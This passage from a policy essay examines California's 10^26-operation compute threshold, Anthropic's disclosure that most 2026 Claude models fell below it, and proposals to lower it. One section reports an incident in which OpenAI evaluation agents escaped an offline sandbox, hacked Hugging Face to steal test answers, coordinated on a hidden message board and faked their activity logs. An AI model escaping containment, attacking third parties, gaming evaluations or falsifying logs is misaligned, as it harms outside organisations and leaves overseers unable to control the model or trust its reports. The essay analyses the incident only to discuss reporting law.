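So far, the defenders are right about the leading companies as a whole. OpenAI's research and development compute cost about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, the year it shrank its flagship training run. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Total compute spending has been growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, according to You. This evidence supports rules based on a company's total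 compute much more than it supports thresholds for individual models.

Epoch AI would still keep compute among the measures regulators use, for much the same reasons as Heim and Koessler. It also expects new abilities to keep appearing in the models with the most compute. It recommends adding tests of finished models, considering rules for applications or whole organizations, and researching better ways to measure compute.

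One such improvement would be to weight each kind of compute differently, but the right weights change quickly. When post-training used 1% as much compute as pretraining and tripling either one helped equally, an operation of reinforcement learning was worth about 100 operations of pretraining. If tripling either still helps equally once the two stages use the same amount of compute, their operations are worth the same. At the growth rate Epoch AI cites, that shift would take eight months, less time than California allows between reviews of its definitions.

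## Frontier models trained below 10^26 operations

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses to train Claude. Most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took considerably fewer. Kaplan published the same figure that day in the post on pretraining loss. California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, so some of the year's leading models were not frontier models under that law.

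IT之家 reports that McCandlish expected the disclosure to put Anthropic at some disadvantage to its competitors but thought the subject too important to keep secret. He said that many recent gains in capability came from better algorithms as well as more compute, which fits METR's finding that faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. He expects progress to get faster as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. He still calls compute an important foundation of AI development, but wants rules to account for what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

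### Which models, and how Anthropic counted

McCandlish did not say which models fell below 10^26. "Most" is a count of releases, so it could include many small models, and several releases may share one pretraining run. The claim that some models below the threshold advanced the frontier is more informative.

Vladimir Nesov, a forum user, guesses that Opus 4.5 through 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Nesov thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, took more than that, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. If so, the threshold still covered Anthropic's strongest models but missed the ones just below them.

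McCandlish said in a follow-up that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. California counts those stages too, so the figure is comparable with the legal threshold. It is less clear whether Anthropic included the compute used to generate synthetic data, or how it treated models that learned from other models. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 partly learned from the pretrained model behind Mythos 5. If so, some of Opus 4.8's ability came from a larger run that would be counted only in Mythos 5's total.

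### How outsiders overestimated

Nesov's earlier guess for the Opus 4 models was 3 × 10^26 operations, and the revision after McCandlish's statement shows how easily an outsider can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Nesov had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, or 78 trillion tokens:

6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^26

The new guess is about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion:

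6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^25

Nesov also cut the estimated hardware from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, and now assumes that Anthropic trained with 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit. H100s perform about half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, so together the two changes cut the estimated number of operations to about a quarter. None of these inputs is public. Nesov chose them partly to fit what Anthropic charges for its models and the profit it probably makes on them, and more than one combination of model size and chip efficiency fits those figures.

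The table compares the disclosure with other figures. The range for GPT-4.5 comes from multiplying 40% of an H100's top speed by Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips OpenAI needed and for how long.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Below 10^26 | McCandlish's statement |
| Claude Opus 4 models | About 7 × 10^25 | Nesov's revised guesses |
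| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's chip estimates |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's working assumption |
| Leading models in general | About 10^27 | Figure used by David Sacks |
| Anthropic's next very large model | 1.5 × 10^27 | Nesov's guess |

Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, used a figure of 10^27 operations, about 14 times the revised guess for Opus. Both figures could be right, because a company that trains less efficiently than Anthropic, or builds a larger model, might well need 10^27. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their figures. Most of the 2026 Claude models did not exceed the American threshold, but anyone who assumes that a frontier model takes 10^27 operations would expect them to exceed it easily.

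In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that other major developers would probably cross that threshold soon. The forecast was sensible because training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. Anthropic may have crossed the threshold with Fable and Mythos, but it also kept releasing strong models trained with less compute than that.

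The disclosure also worried backslashN because of Plan A, a proposal for an international agreement on AI. The plan would make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that governments were monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's drafters thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

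Nesov replies that it depends on which abilities are dangerous. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and Anthropic's methods have since become about three times as efficient, a new model of the same strength would still take about 10^26, and one as strong as Fable 5.2 would take more. A threshold of 10^26 could therefore cover a new Fable, but only until efficiency improves again.

### The Hugging Face break-in

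California's law had its first big test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model, with some of the usual safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. They found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online, and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the evaluation.

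According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He may have meant the severity of the incident or the amount of compute used to train the model.

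The office later suggested that severity explains the gap. A spokesperson said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) also attributes the gap to the law's high bar for incidents.

The bar is certainly high. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of them require actual harm:

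- someone gains access to a model's parameters without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm

The break-in injured nobody, which leaves the fourth kind. It covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to bring it out, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably fell outside such a test, since OpenAI was testing for hacking skill and not for an attack on a real company. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk the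 hardest condition to satisfy.

The case for deception became stronger in late August, more than two weeks after Snow testified, when METR and Redwood reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Even with that evidence, a lawyer could argue that stealing test answers and causing little financial damage doesn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

McCandlish instead says that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold alone. That would be a sufficient explanation if neither of the models behind the agents took more than 10^26 operations to train, because the fourth category applies only to a "frontier model", however deceptive the agents were.

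OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, and a rough calculation doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol used less than 10^26 operations. Its pretraining loss is about 0.82, compared with 0.876 for GPT-4.5. With unchanged methods, that improvement would take about 2 to 4 times GPT-4.5's compute. But GPT-5.6 Sol came about 17 months after GPT-4.5, and methods that become 3 times as efficient each year would cut the compute needed by a factor of almost 5 over that period. Combining these figures with the range for GPT-4.5 gives about 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 operations for GPT-5.6 Sol, before post-training.

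The state's November 2026 report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", mainly addresses the first explanation. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the accompanying announcement, calls for broader incident reporting and does not mention training compute. As Wiblin describes the recommendations, companies would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt no one. The deadline for most reports would drop from 15 days to two.

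The narrow definition of an incident is therefore the better documented reason there was no report, and it was probably enough by itself. The compute threshold may have been a second reason. Legislators who want a report next time have to address both. If they broaden the definition but still apply it only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a company could lose control of one of the smaller Claude models and not have to report it.

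If McCandlish's explanation is right, the earlier bill SB 1047 might have missed these models too, because it also started from a threshold of 10^26 operations. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. It had broader safety duties than SB 53, including outside audits and a way to shut models down.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state did not need an incident report to sue, but it learned about the break-in because the two companies chose to disclose it.

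### Avoiding a threshold and falling below it

A developer evades a threshold if it stops training early because of the rule. A model can also fall below the threshold because its developer found a way to train it with less compute or saw no profit in a larger run. The circumvention argument concerns only evasion, and McCandlish's statement doesn't show that Anthropic evaded a threshold.

There is no public evidence that any frontier developer has held back a training run to stay below 10^26, and several facts suggest that Anthropic did not:

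- Economists look for avoidance of a tax bracket by checking whether incomes bunch just below it. A developer avoiding a compute threshold would likewise stop just short, at perhaps 9 × 10^25, because every operation it gives up beyond that makes the model weaker for no legal benefit. McCandlish said that many Claude models took considerably less than 10^26.
- Anthropic has been recommending a lower threshold since June 2026, and it told the public that the current one misses most of its models.
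- If Nesov is right about Fable and Mythos, Anthropic is a frontier developer anyway. Keeping the Opus models small would spare it some duties for those models but not the duty to publish a safety framework.

OpenAI's history also suggests ordinary business reasons for training below 10^26 operations. It trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and released it in August 2025, when no American threshold was in force. President Trump had revoked the federal one in January, and SB 53 did not take effect until 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The European threshold already applied to new models, but it is ten times lower.

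Anthropic has delayed a large pretraining run until January 2027, though for a different purpose. Nesov mentions the delay and links to an essay in which Amodei lists voluntary steps to slow frontier AI development. Nesov expects the run to use about 15 times as much compute as California's threshold, so delaying it does not avoid the law.

This evidence doesn't prove the point, because compute totals don't show why a company stopped training, and a company that had stopped early for legal reasons probably wouldn't announce it. The law has also given companies little reason to stop early, since for now it mostly requires paperwork.

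SB 53 had been in force for 11 months before the public learned that most new Claude models were below its threshold. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing on OpenAI, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Mission Local also quotes her as saying it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. If she meant compute, this contradicts estimates the Carnegie Endowment reported a few weeks after the law passed. Legislators can hardly tell whether companies are evading the law or training more efficiently if they don't know which models are above the threshold.

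Evasion and efficiency also call for different remedies. Stricter counting rules, audits and larger fines might deter a company that holds back or hides operations, but they wouldn't affect one that honestly reports training a model with 7 × 10^25 operations. To cover that model, the law would need a lower threshold or a test that doesn't depend on a single model's compute, such as the company-level rules that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

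### Lowering the threshold to 10^25

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. It now recommends 10^25 for models from large developers, which is also the main European threshold. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. If a competitor needs 2 × 10^26 operations to match a Claude model that took 7 × 10^25, the 10^26 threshold already covers the competitor's model, and the change would newly cover only the Claude model. His expectation implies that several Claude models took between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which puts them above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

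Sacks objects that such a low threshold would burden smaller firms. This objection has some force, because at the price Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. If frontier models took 10^27 operations, as Sacks assumes, a startup using 10^25 would also be using only a hundredth of the leaders' compute. But it would be using a seventh of the compute of a Claude model trained with 7 × 10^25, so it could be much closer to the frontier than the objection suggests.

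SB 53 already has the kind of revenue test usually proposed to exempt small firms, set at $500 million a year, but frontier model developers below that level must still publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. If legislators replaced 10^26 with 10^25 in the definition of a frontier model, those duties would apply to startups. To exempt startups, legislators would have to apply the lower figure only to large developers, as Anthropic suggests, and keep 10^26 for everyone else.

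A small company with an unusually strong model would then still not be covered. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, would be below even the lower threshold. The Carnegie Endowment notes that SB 53 also didn't cover DeepSeek's models in 2025, although tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

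Forecasts of how many models each threshold would cover are uncertain, because they rely on the kind of outside estimate that McCandlish says is too high for Claude. Mondaq cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027. If training compute across the field grows fourfold a year, it takes about 20 months to increase tenfold, so the number of models above 10^25 at any time should roughly match the number above 10^26 20 months later. About 30 models would then have passed 10^25 by 2025, and many more would have done so by the end of 2026. A revenue test would leave far fewer companies to regulate than models, since one large developer may release half a dozen models in a year.

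California has not decided which developers its next AI law should cover. The governor has promised baseline standards for "all AI developers", while Wiblin describes standards for every large frontier company. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list the choice of companies in *Trust but Verify* as one of the design decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

The lower threshold would also have to take effect soon to be much use. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December 2026, but Wiblin notes that a law passed in 2027 would normally not take effect until January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect immediately but needs two-thirds of each house. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

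Suppose a model as capable as a 2026 Opus takes 7 × 10^25 operations in December 2026. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could build an equally capable model with less than 10^25 operations from about September 2028, eight months after a normal law took effect. If it falls by a factor of 10 each year, a developer could do so by October 2027, before the law applied to anyone.
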